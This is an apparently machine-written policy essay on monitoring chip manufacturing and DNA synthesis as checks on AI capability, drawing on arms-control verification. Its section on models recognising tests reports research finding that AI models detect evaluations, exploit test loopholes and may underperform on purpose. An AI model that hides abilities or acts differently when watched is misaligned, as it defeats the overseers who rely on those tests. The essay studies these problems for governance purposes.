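# Monitoring Physical Manufacturing as a Check on AI Capability

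## Two reasons to watch factories and laboratories

Monitoring physical manufacturing as a check on artificial intelligence (AI) means watching the production of tangible goods to learn, or to limit, what AI systems can do and what people can do with them. Some AI policy researchers and government officials support the idea. They start from the fact that a factory is much harder to copy or hide than a trained AI model, which is a computer file that anyone who has it can copy, hide or send abroad.

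Monitoring physical manufacturing covers two proposals. The first is chip monitoring. Advanced models need very large numbers of specialised processors, so a government that knows who makes and buys them knows something about who could build a powerful model, and can try to keep that group small. The second is product monitoring, which tracks the manufacture of things AI might help someone make, such as a pathogen, a toxin or perhaps one day a nanoscale device. A virus design can't infect anyone until someone makes the virus, and that person usually needs a supplier, who can refuse the order.

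Success in monitoring chips would be little evidence that virus production can be monitored too. The same processor can answer a student's questions or train a model that designs toxins, so a count of chips shows how many there are and who owns them, but not what they will be used for. An order for DNA reveals much more, because the sequence itself often shows what the buyer wants to make. However, chip monitoring applies before a model exists and bears on all its capabilities, whereas product monitoring covers only dangers that involve getting a physical product from a supplier, which excludes fraud and cyberattacks.

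### How a model is trained and run

Most current AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. An algorithm sets the weights during training. As the network processes billions or trillions of examples, the algorithm repeatedly measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The resulting very long list of weights is essentially the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which an expert team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, reports that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of processors. Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training, which usually takes much less computing.

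Inference means running the finished model on a new request. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a single inference uses a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a training run, but popular services handle so many requests that inference takes up most of the world's AI computing.

These processors are AI chips, high-end data-centre chips built for the calculations that train and run models. The best known are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for drawing images and AI researchers took up around 2010. Processors in cars and appliances are not AI chips. In 2023 the leading Nvidia chips cost between $10,000 and $40,000 each, according to an essay in the magazine Asterisk by an employee of the AI company Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity.

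People in the field call computing power "compute", and they count it in chips, in operations per second, or in the total number of operations a job consumes (FLOP, for floating-point operations). These measures connect by simple arithmetic. If *N* chips each perform *p* operations per second, and the developer keeps them usefully busy for a fraction *u* of a period of *t* seconds, the total compute is

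*C* = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t*.

A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government of training runs above *C* = 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Nvidia's H100, a chip often used as the unit for comparing clusters, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that in practice, a reasonable guess for a well-run cluster, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 32,000 H100s working for three months. So a government that knows *N*, the number of chips an owner has, can work out the most that owner could train in a given time. It does not know how hard the chips worked or on what, and a developer with a tenth as many could reach the same total in about two and a half years.

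### What a DNA synthesis company does

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T. A DNA synthesis company takes a string of those letters from a customer, builds the corresponding molecule and ships it. Laboratories routinely buy such DNA for gene therapy and much ordinary research.

The trade worries security specialists because a virus is little more than a stretch of genetic code, often a short one, in a protein shell. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. Viral sequences are often free online, and someone who has one can in principle order the DNA in pieces and join them without a natural sample. Microbiologists built the poliovirus genome this way in 2002 for $300,000. The same material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the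 DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. Making a working virus still takes skill and equipment, and IFP knows of no case in which anyone used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, but it argues that AI may soon spread the skill more widely.

A synthesis company is well placed to intervene because an order shows both the sequence and the customer. Checking both before making the DNA is called synthesis screening. IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which a government might step in between a plan and a pathogen, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and judged synthetic DNA the most promising. An order for a fragment of smallpox is much harder to explain innocently than an order for a pipette, which has many uses. Governments would also have fairly few firms to deal with. Roughly 200 in the world make DNA of gene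 length, a third of them in China and a quarter in the United States. IFP campaigns for compulsory screening, so its ranking is an advocate's, but the point about what an order reveals doesn't depend on that ranking. Many suppliers do not check their orders. IFP had a short fragment of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions.

### Capability and the evidence for it

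A capability is something a system can do, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Some kinds of evidence for a capability are much better than others.

The most direct evidence of what a model can do comes from testing it. But test results do not reliably predict what a system will do in real use, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Models also now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. Much of the appeal of monitoring hardware is that it avoids this weakness, since a chip cannot behave differently when inspected, although its owners can.

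Compute is less direct evidence. Sastry and colleagues consider it, other things being equal, one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, because models have kept gaining abilities as developers trained them with more of it. But they concede that it is only a rough proxy. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, cheap improvements after training can change a model a great deal, and some small specialised models are dangerous. Evidently for this last reason, the 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than for other models.

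Chip ownership is one step further from capability, since it shows only what somebody could have trained. To infer a capability from it, an analyst has to make assumptions about how long the chips ran, what they were computing, how good the algorithms were and what the developer did to the model after training, any of which could be wrong.

Product monitoring avoids this difficulty because it requires no information about the AI. A company can refuse an order for smallpox genes without knowing whether the design came from a language model, a textbook or the buyer's own head. This makes harm easier to prevent, but even a perfect screening system would not show a government what AI can do. Product monitoring is therefore a "check on AI capability" only in the loose sense that it checks one route from capability to damage.

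### Monitoring, restriction and verification

Arms control has long distinguished monitoring from verification more strictly than discussions of AI policy, which often use the words interchangeably. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and VERTIC, a London verification centre, defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement comply with it. Monitoring is the part that obtains the information, by satellite, camera, sensor or inspector. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a briefing for the US Congress, adds that the final judgement is more political than technical. Treaty language can be vague and the data nearly always have gaps, so political leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters.

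Verification therefore needs a rule. Inspectors can count every chip leaving a factory, but the count verifies compliance only if someone has made a commitment about chips.

Restriction is different again, because it changes what people can do or are allowed to do. Governments can monitor without restricting, as with the executive order's reporting duty: a developer had to tell the government about a very large training run but could then carry on with it. They can also restrict without seeing much. In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most relevant AI chips to Chinese organisations, and Sastry and colleagues noted serious doubts about how well officials were enforcing the ban.

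States can prevent large-scale AI training by making sure that nobody has the hardware, or by allowing the hardware and making sure that nobody uses it for such training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes the second approach for existing chips so that they can keep running existing services. This requires finding out what the chips are computing, which is much harder than finding out where they are. Where inspectors cannot be confident, the draft requires the chips to be switched off.

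DNA companies that screen orders monitor and restrict in nearly the same step, since they read each order and then fill or refuse it. Someone else would do the verification, such as an auditor who places disguised test orders to see which companies catch them. Several such tests have taken place, and IFP concludes from them that a determined buyer can still get hazardous sequences from companies that screen badly or not at all.

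### From export controls to compute governance

Governments treated computer hardware as strategic long before anyone worried about powerful AI. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies ran a joint export regime, CoCom, that kept advanced computers and chip-making equipment from the Soviet bloc for military reasons. Proposals to slow AI by restricting hardware came much later, from people outside government. Berglas made one informally between 2009 and 2012, and the writer Gwern Branwen developed the idea at length in an essay, *Slowing Moore's Law*, most of which dates from about 2012.

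Branwen asked whether a government could deliberately slow Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and more powerful chips. The aim would be to delay whole brain emulation, the hypothetical running of a scanned human brain on a computer. Emulation would need enormous computing power, which depends on further progress in chips. That progress depends on a few extremely expensive factories, called fabs, so states could delay emulation by regulating or destroying them. Branwen declined to argue that they should, and pointed out that slower economic growth also leads to deaths.

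The middle of this chain is its strongest part. A fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and by 2012 the estimate for one Taiwanese plant was above $9 billion. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at an older level of precision, but only five could at the newest level of the time. Branwen also collected examples of accidents to show how brittle production is. In 2010 a power dip of about 0.07 seconds stopped a Toshiba memory plant. The plant took two days to recover, and the stoppage cut world output of that type of memory for the quarter by an estimated 7.5 per cent. After floods in Thailand in 2011, hard drives stayed expensive for years, much longer than Branwen had forecast, though Branwen allows that mergers among the manufacturers probably contributed.

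The first link is weaker. The estimates Branwen cites for emulation range from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴³ operations per second, and supercomputers were expected to reach the lower figure by 2019, which would have left regulators hardly any time. The political case is weaker still, as Branwen knew. Branwen concluded that no state would ever bomb a fab to delay AI, because the United States did not try to destroy the Soviet nuclear programme by force in the 1940s, when the case for doing so looked far clearer. China also seemed very unlikely to join any agreement that threatened its growth.

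Branwen supposed that AI written from scratch might get by on much less hardware than an emulated brain, given clever enough algorithms, in which case slowing chips would chiefly have changed which of them arrived first. What came instead was deep learning, which consumes compute on a huge scale, and so the argument about fabs now applies to a kind of AI that the essay was not aiming at. The essay's discussion of secret production is just as relevant. A fab needs tens of megawatts of power, great quantities of water and a very large building, whereas people make methamphetamine in bathrooms. Advanced technology, Branwen argued, is easier to suppress than simple technology. That is encouraging for chip monitoring and rather less so for product monitoring, because much of biology can happen in a small room. (Branwen did suspect that bioweapons demand more hands-on knowledge than people assume.)

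Later writers remained interested in fabs but mostly dropped the idea of stopping them. Sastry and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Hwang as among the first to highlight the importance of compute for governing AI. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI observed that chips come from materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". The Asterisk essay took up this remark in 2023 and proposed a register of advanced chips, based on the serial numbers that manufacturers already apply, and a duty to declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, it pointed to a method from Yonadav Shavit, then a doctoral student at Harvard, in which chips would store occasional snapshots of their work for a regulator to examine.

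By February 2024 the subject was known as compute governance and had something like a standard text, a paper by Sastry and eighteen colleagues from OpenAI, several universities and policy institutes. They argued that chips are easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, because chips are physical goods from a very concentrated supply chain. They disagreed among themselves about which policies would be wise, but recommended leaving small-scale computing alone.

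DNA synthesis screening developed separately. A consortium of DNA companies has voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade because of a concern about dangerous pathogens that was originally unrelated to AI. AI has since made that concern more urgent, and the two lines of work now share the claim that physical materials are easier to monitor than code.

Whether production is easier to observe than software may depend on the product. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them, whereas gene-length DNA has 200 suppliers. Scale may matter even more. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors could follow new chips from the factory at almost any level of ambition, but that finding chips already in hidden buildings gets harder as the buildings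 shrink and stops working at some size, which they call the enforcement breaking point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise recommends tracking chips over hoping to detect rogue data centres. The question to test is which products, if any, are easier to observe than software, and down to what size of operation.

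## Why making things may be easier to observe than running software

The case for watching production rather than programs rests on five premises:

1. The dangerous capability needs a physical product, such as a large cluster of AI chips or a synthetic virus.
2. Making or running that product leaves signs that outsiders can detect.
3. Few producers can make it.
4. An authority can count the units and keep them from particular people.
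5. Software lacks these properties.

Someone could accept all five premises and still want software audits, because the things that are easiest to observe may not be the most informative. The premises support the claim that physical inspections are more reliable than software audits, because the owner of a factory or data centre has fewer ways to fool an inspector than the owner of a program has.

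### Four properties of AI chips

Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from Sastry and colleagues, who identify four properties that make computing power governable. Detectability means that outsiders can notice large-scale AI work because it uses so many resources, often thousands of chips in a data centre with a heavy power supply. Excludability means that whoever holds the hardware can stop others from using it. Quantifiability means that people can easily measure, report and verify computing power. Supply chain concentration means that a few firms dominate key steps of production and supply is slow to expand.

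They also rated the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, for the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

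These are expert judgements, and one of them counts against the argument. Trained models rate high for concentration, so the claim that software lacks all four properties is too strong. The rating is presumably high because only tens of organisations work at the frontier. A regulator who wants to audit the most advanced models therefore knows whom to ask, at least until somebody publishes or steals the weights.

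### Dangers that need little hardware

The need for a physical product is obvious for pathogens, but much less so for AI models. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, roughly a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 took. AlphaFold is useful rather than dangerous, but a dangerous specialised model might take just as little computation to train. On the assumptions used earlier for a run of 10²⁶ operations, about 32 H100s could perform 10²³ operations in three months. They would fit in four servers and draw about 41 kilowatts, which a satellite would not detect.

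Running a model takes even less hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a frontier model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so someone who steals the weights can run it without a large cluster.

They reply with a narrower claim, that controls on compute suit dangers from a few enormous general-purpose models and that small specialised models need some other remedy. The compute needed for any fixed level of ability falls every year, but as long as bigger training runs keep producing better models, the most capable ones will come from whoever has the most chips. On this view, a government that watches large clusters can see who is likely to reach a dangerous capability first. It then has an unknown amount of time before smaller groups can reach it too.

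### Signs of production, and how to hide them

An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 such chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the figure for 100,000 chips at about 130 megawatts. The buildings can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and the builders need permits and a power allocation. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, which is few enough for a government to review one by one.

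However, it is easier to see a data centre than to tell what it is used for. Most large ones hold general-purpose machines, so people may not be able to tell AI training from web hosting in an aerial photograph. Owners can also hide the building underground or inside another industrial site. They might not need the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not think anyone can fully rule out a hidden facility of even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect one that size to be hard to conceal.

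One reply is that hiding one sign tends to create another. A buried data centre needs excavation, and one off the grid needs fuel or a reactor. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers an extreme case and concludes that a state could run 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, but only in demanding conditions, and that maintenance might reveal the site even if nobody had noticed the construction. No single method of detection would be enough. This reply seems good for industrial projects but gets weaker as the project shrinks, and it hardly applies to a biology laboratory, which looks much the same from outside whatever is happening inside. For that reason, product monitoring relies on orders placed with suppliers.

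### Few producers, countable units

Chip production is now concentrated in firms such as TSMC and ASML, but this could change, and controls give the countries they exclude a reason to build their own industry. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that newcomers would be slow, since ASML's most advanced machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also mention an argument that other equipment could make high-end chips, though significantly less efficiently, and a government that badly wants chips may accept that. It would be safer to expect concentration to help with monitoring for some years, not indefinitely. It also helps only with new chips, not with those that customers already own.

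Chips are easy to count, and their speed, memory and connections are easy to measure. They are also rival goods, meaning that while one person is using a chip's full capacity, nobody else can use it. Information is harder to restrict because many people can copy it and use it at once. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and once a paper or file is public, deleting the original does not remove the copies.

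Only whoever holds a chip can withhold it, though, and that is rarely the government. Most AI developers rent chips over the internet from a cloud provider, so a customer who cannot buy chips may still be able to use them. The provider can cut off such a customer, or a hacker it has detected, at any moment, while no one can cut off access to a copied file in this way. But the provider first has to know who the customer is and have some idea of what they are doing. So even physical control of chips depends in practice on non-physical measures such as identity checks and usage records.

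### Copied weights and altered code

Stealing a chip leaves a gap in the rack, but copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place and working, so an inspector checking for missing items would find nothing wrong. The copy can run on a small amount of hardware anywhere. Sastry and colleagues doubt that regulators could reliably find everywhere a given model is being run, particularly by criminals or a hostile state. They cite this as a reason to regulate development as well as use.

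Inspectors who can see the software still face other problems. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) discusses them in connection with military drones. Machine-learned programs can be too complicated for even the best engineers to decipher, they run without visible signs, and their owners have strong reasons to keep them secret. The owner can also change the code after the inspectors leave.

Mittelsteadt proposes using cryptographic hashing to detect such changes. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and in practice any alteration to the file produces a different string. Inspectors can record the hash of the approved software and compute it again on a later visit. If the hashes match, the approved file is intact, but the owner may still be running another version on a machine the inspectors have never visited.

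### Models that recognise a test

The most distinctive weakness of software audits is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in twelve models, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The researchers showed each model the records and asked up to five questions about each one, such as whether the exchange served a real need or was meant to assess the model. A record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record would outscore a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI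 and Google.

This is what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues regard it as an upper bound on what models would recognise unprompted, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody checked. The scores also depend partly on which model produced the record. In a separate experiment, this accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation, because every model in the comparison rated one Claude model's sessions as the most like real use.

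Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models with public weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts, one introducing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and computed the average difference between the internal states the two kinds produced. They then used that difference to sort new prompts into real conversations and benchmark questions. This worked better than chance in at least one layer of every model, with an AUROC above 0.7. But when the models answered 1,000 questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers contained no hint that it had recognised the test. So an auditor can't assume that a model which never mentions a test has failed to recognise it. Frequent mentions are a problem too. Heidari and colleagues recount a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give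 a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Recognising a test matters little unless it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values skew their answers, found that bias fell greatly in almost all the models when each prompt opened with a statement that it was part of an evaluation. However, these models were told about the test rather than left to work it out, and without the statement most showed little or no clear sign of suspicion. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and so changed how often it complied with harmful requests. In contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition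 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are under test. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

Auditors have good evidence that models can recognise tests, and some evidence that recognising them changes the models' behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety scores may become optimistic upper bounds. But most of these behavioural results are about good conduct, such as avoiding bias or refusing a harmful request. They don't settle whether a model would deliberately do badly to hide an ability (sandbagging), which is the more important question for a check on capability.

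### Research that needs one server

AI also improves through ideas, and a ban on large training runs would not stop people from having them. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asked how governments could verify a ban on research that makes AI more capable. Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favours such a ban, but Scher is uncertain how easy it would be to verify.

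AI research can be hard to detect because some of it needs little hardware. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed less than the capacity of eight H100s, which is a single server. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so a research team that wants to push the frontier will eventually need many more chips, which are easier for inspectors to find.

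One of Scher's proposals uses this. Suppose a team develops a forbidden training method on a hidden server. To benefit much, it will want to use the method on a big cluster, and inspectors already monitor most of those. If they review the code that runs there, perhaps with automated tools that protect trade secrets, they may notice a method that nobody had published before the ban. Even this review depends on somebody having found the chips, because it would fail if the team also had a large secret data centre. Scher calls such data centres the hardest problem in the whole subject.

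Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms. Those aimed at covert projects focus mainly on people and include whistleblowing, interviews, searches and sting operations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, offers informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher thinks an AI agreement could copy this scheme. The number of researchers who matter is probably in the tens of thousands, few enough to make this approach plausible, though watching them all would raise questions of civil liberty. It would become less plausible if AI systems took over most of the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any staff, leaving few potential informants.

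### What software audits establish

An audit can show what a model does, which a chip count cannot. If a model completes a dangerous task in a test, it has the ability, even if it knew it was being tested. Failure is much less informative because the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have deliberately underperformed, and as Scher points out, nobody can currently put an upper bound on a model's abilities. Tests could still serve as an alarm. If an agreement had frozen both compute and research, an unexplained jump in what a company's models can do would be a reason to investigate the company.

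Auditors could also see much more than they usually do. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, notes that developers mostly give them black-box access, so they can query a model but cannot examine its weights or training data. Harack proposes confidential computing, a feature of recent AI chips that lets a company run an agreed program on its private data and prove to an outsider that the right program ran on the right data, while revealing only the result. OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated such an exchange with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, in which each side also kept its own data private. A developer might use the technique to show that its training data contains no dangerous biology, or a customer might use it to confirm which model is answering. Harack considers it good enough for commercial systems, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United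 States or China.

An audit covers only the models, data and code that a company has handed over, and better cryptography won't change that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, divides verification into confirming that declared uses of compute follow the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Software audits are suited to the first task, but the second requires accounting for the chips, which is where I think monitoring production has its real advantage.

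### Illustration: five weak checks together

Suppose that five checks each have a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular violation, and that they work independently. (The numbers are invented.) The violator escapes only by getting past all five, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17 per cent. In general, *n* independent checks that each succeed with probability *p* have a combined chance of

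*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

which here is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the checks being independent. Suppose instead that half of all violations happen at secret sites where none of the five checks works, and that each check independently catches 60 per cent of the rest. Each check still catches 30 per cent overall, but together they catch only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49 per cent. If all five always succeed or fail together, they catch 30 per cent, the same as one check alone.

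False alarms add up in the same way. If each check has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an innocent party, five independent checks have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that they call largely independent: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. The weaknesses they describe give some reason to doubt that independence. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on how loyal the people in a secret project are, so a small and committed team could defeat both. Interception devices and power sensors have to be attached to chips, so neither can record anything from a chip that inspectors haven't found. The human methods are at least available now, whereas Baker and colleagues expect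 that cheats could get around the technical ones until engineers have developed them much further.

### Deterring a party that cannot afford exposure

A detection rate of 83 per cent, or even 49, may be enough to prevent cheating. Cryptographers use the term covert adversary, from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, for a party that is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. A state that has signed a treaty is often in this position, because if caught it could lose the treaty, its reputation and perhaps its trade.

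Let *G* be what the state gains if it cheats successfully, *L* what it loses if someone catches it, and *P* the chance of that. Cheating is a bad bet when

*P* × *L* > (1 − *P*) × *G*.

With a single 30 per cent check, the loss must be at least 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. With five independent checks, a loss of a fifth of the gain is enough, and with the partly dependent ones, the loss must be about equal to the gain. Mittelsteadt argues more loosely that a mechanism that leaves a potential cheat unsure about the chance of discovery can reduce harm even if it guarantees nothing.

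Covert violators also have to avoid detection every time, unlike open adversaries, who can fail and try again, so their risk of being caught grows the longer they continue. If inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each month of discovering a hidden data centre, they have a 46 per cent chance over a year, assuming the months are independent. This favours monitoring physical things, since a large cluster has to stand somewhere for months, whereas someone stealing a set of weights only has to copy it once.

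The argument weakens if the gain from cheating is large enough. Harack mentions the possibility that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give the state that controlled it a permanent military advantage. A government that believed this might accept almost any risk of exposure. Cheaters can also practice in private on copies of the monitoring equipment. If a device detects their cheating, they can blame a malfunction, which will sound believable if the device has raised false alarms before.

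Discovery also has to come early enough. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that verification should detect a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator any benefit. Inspectors who find an illegal training run halfway through can have it stopped, but a week after it ends, the weights may already be in several countries. The risk of discovery also does little to deter someone who expects to die in an attack or intends to claim credit for it, so a company that receives an order for smallpox genes has to refuse it.

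## What arms control shows about monitoring production

Treaties restrict nuclear material, chemicals, missiles and germs, all of which are physical things that somebody has to make, but inspectors don't monitor them equally well. Inspectors track plutonium by the kilogram, while the treaty on biological weapons has no inspectors. This suggests that being physical isn't enough to make an activity verifiable.

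### Accounting for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the most developed system. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make any. The agency verifies this through checks known as safeguards, which track uranium and plutonium rather than bombs. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), safeguards focus on these materials because getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, whereas design and assembly are relatively simple. Baker adds that the material is rare and radioactive, which makes it unusually easy to track.

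The agency's standard measure is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA sets this at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for highly enriched uranium, counting only uranium-235, the form used in bombs. It also estimates how fast a state could turn each material into bomb parts: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium still in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Baker reports that some critics think the quantities are two to eight times too high, and others think the timetable is out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster.

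Material accountancy then works much like a bank reconciliation:

1. The operator divides the plant into zones and measures all nuclear material that enters or leaves each zone.
2. At intervals, the operator measures everything actually present.
3. The operator compares that figure with what the records say should be there.
4. The state reports the results to the IAEA, whose inspectors examine the records and repeat some of the measurements.

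The difference between the records and the measurement is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. If a zone starts with *S* kilograms, receives *R*, ships *D* and ends with *E*, then

MUF = (*S* + *R* − *D*) − *E*.

Suppose that a plant extracting plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kg, receives 1,000 kg and ships 980 kg (the numbers are invented). It should have 70 kg left, but the operator finds 66 kg, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 4 kg. This gap may be only measurement error, because the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1 per cent at plants of this type, which here is a standard deviation of about 10 kg.

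This uncertainty could also hide a theft. Measurement error alone would produce a gap above about 16 kg one year in twenty. If inspectors investigated only gaps larger than that, they would notice the loss of 8 kg, enough for a bomb, about one time in five. At a plant a tenth the size, the uncertainty would be about 1 kg and the same theft would be obvious. Because large plants are harder to audit, though easier to find, operators of some keep running accounts that inspectors can check more often.

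The problem mostly disappears when the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. For these, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero, and any gap requires an investigation. Chips are countable in the same way, which supports the proposals for inspecting chip factories.

### Samples, seals and cameras

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. If a store holds 400 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a thief who empties four has enough for a bomb. Inspectors must check 175 cans to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, but each check is quick because an empty can is easy to spot. A more careful thief might take 100 grams from each of 80 cans, which a quick check could miss. But a fifth of the cans would then be short, so inspectors would have the same chance of finding one by measuring just 11 cans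 precisely. The IAEA combines both methods and, according to Baker, aims for a detection probability of 90 to 95 per cent for the most sensitive material.

Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure again. Inspectors close a container with a seal that shows tampering and is hard to counterfeit, or they leave a camera running in the storage area. If the seal is intact and nobody has approached the container, the last measurement still holds. Inspectors also compare the building with its declared floor plan during and after construction, in case the design would make it easy to remove material unseen.

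A state can still try to cheat, and the IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. Yet Baker finds no case in which a state tried to divert a significant quantity from a plant under the NPT's standard safeguards. Iraq did plan to seize safeguarded reactor fuel after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but the Gulf War interrupted the plan. States that wanted a bomb mostly built separate facilities outside these safeguards.

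### How Iraq escaped safeguards

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear facilities and found nothing alarming in the accounts there. Meanwhile, Iraq was working towards a bomb in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings that inspectors visited. It tried several ways of enriching uranium, including electromagnetic separation, a method from the wartime American bomb project that other countries had long abandoned as inefficient. Other governments learned how far Iraq had got only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991.

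The relevant material had never entered Iraq's accounts, so better measurement at the declared plants would not have helped. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under the same kind of agreement, and the IAEA missed them.

Experts cited by Baker suggest that the system had such a large gap because its negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and thought most states could not build a complete production chain alone. According to these experts, the negotiators also considered wide-ranging inspections politically unacceptable and knew of no good method for finding hidden sites. Baker warns that the experts offer little evidence for these explanations.

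Part of the gap came from inspectors' habit of concentrating on declared plants. The standard agreement applies to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state has declared it. After the Iraqi discovery, the IAEA concluded that it already had powers it had not been using, such as taking environmental samples.

### What the Additional Protocol changed

In 1993 the IAEA began a programme to check whether states' declarations were complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a template for agreements that states can add to their existing ones. A state that adopts one must report much more, including uranium mines, other buildings on nuclear sites, and research on the fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. It must also report factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium. This requirement is the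 closest nuclear equivalent to monitoring the companies that make chip-making machines.

Inspectors can visit the reported places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to visit almost any other location, but at first they can take only environmental samples there. A state that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location instead. To take a sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory checks it for particles of nuclear material that the state's declared work doesn't explain. This can reveal work that has already stopped. Samples from three suspect sites in Iran contained uranium particles from human activity, and Iran struggled to explain them.

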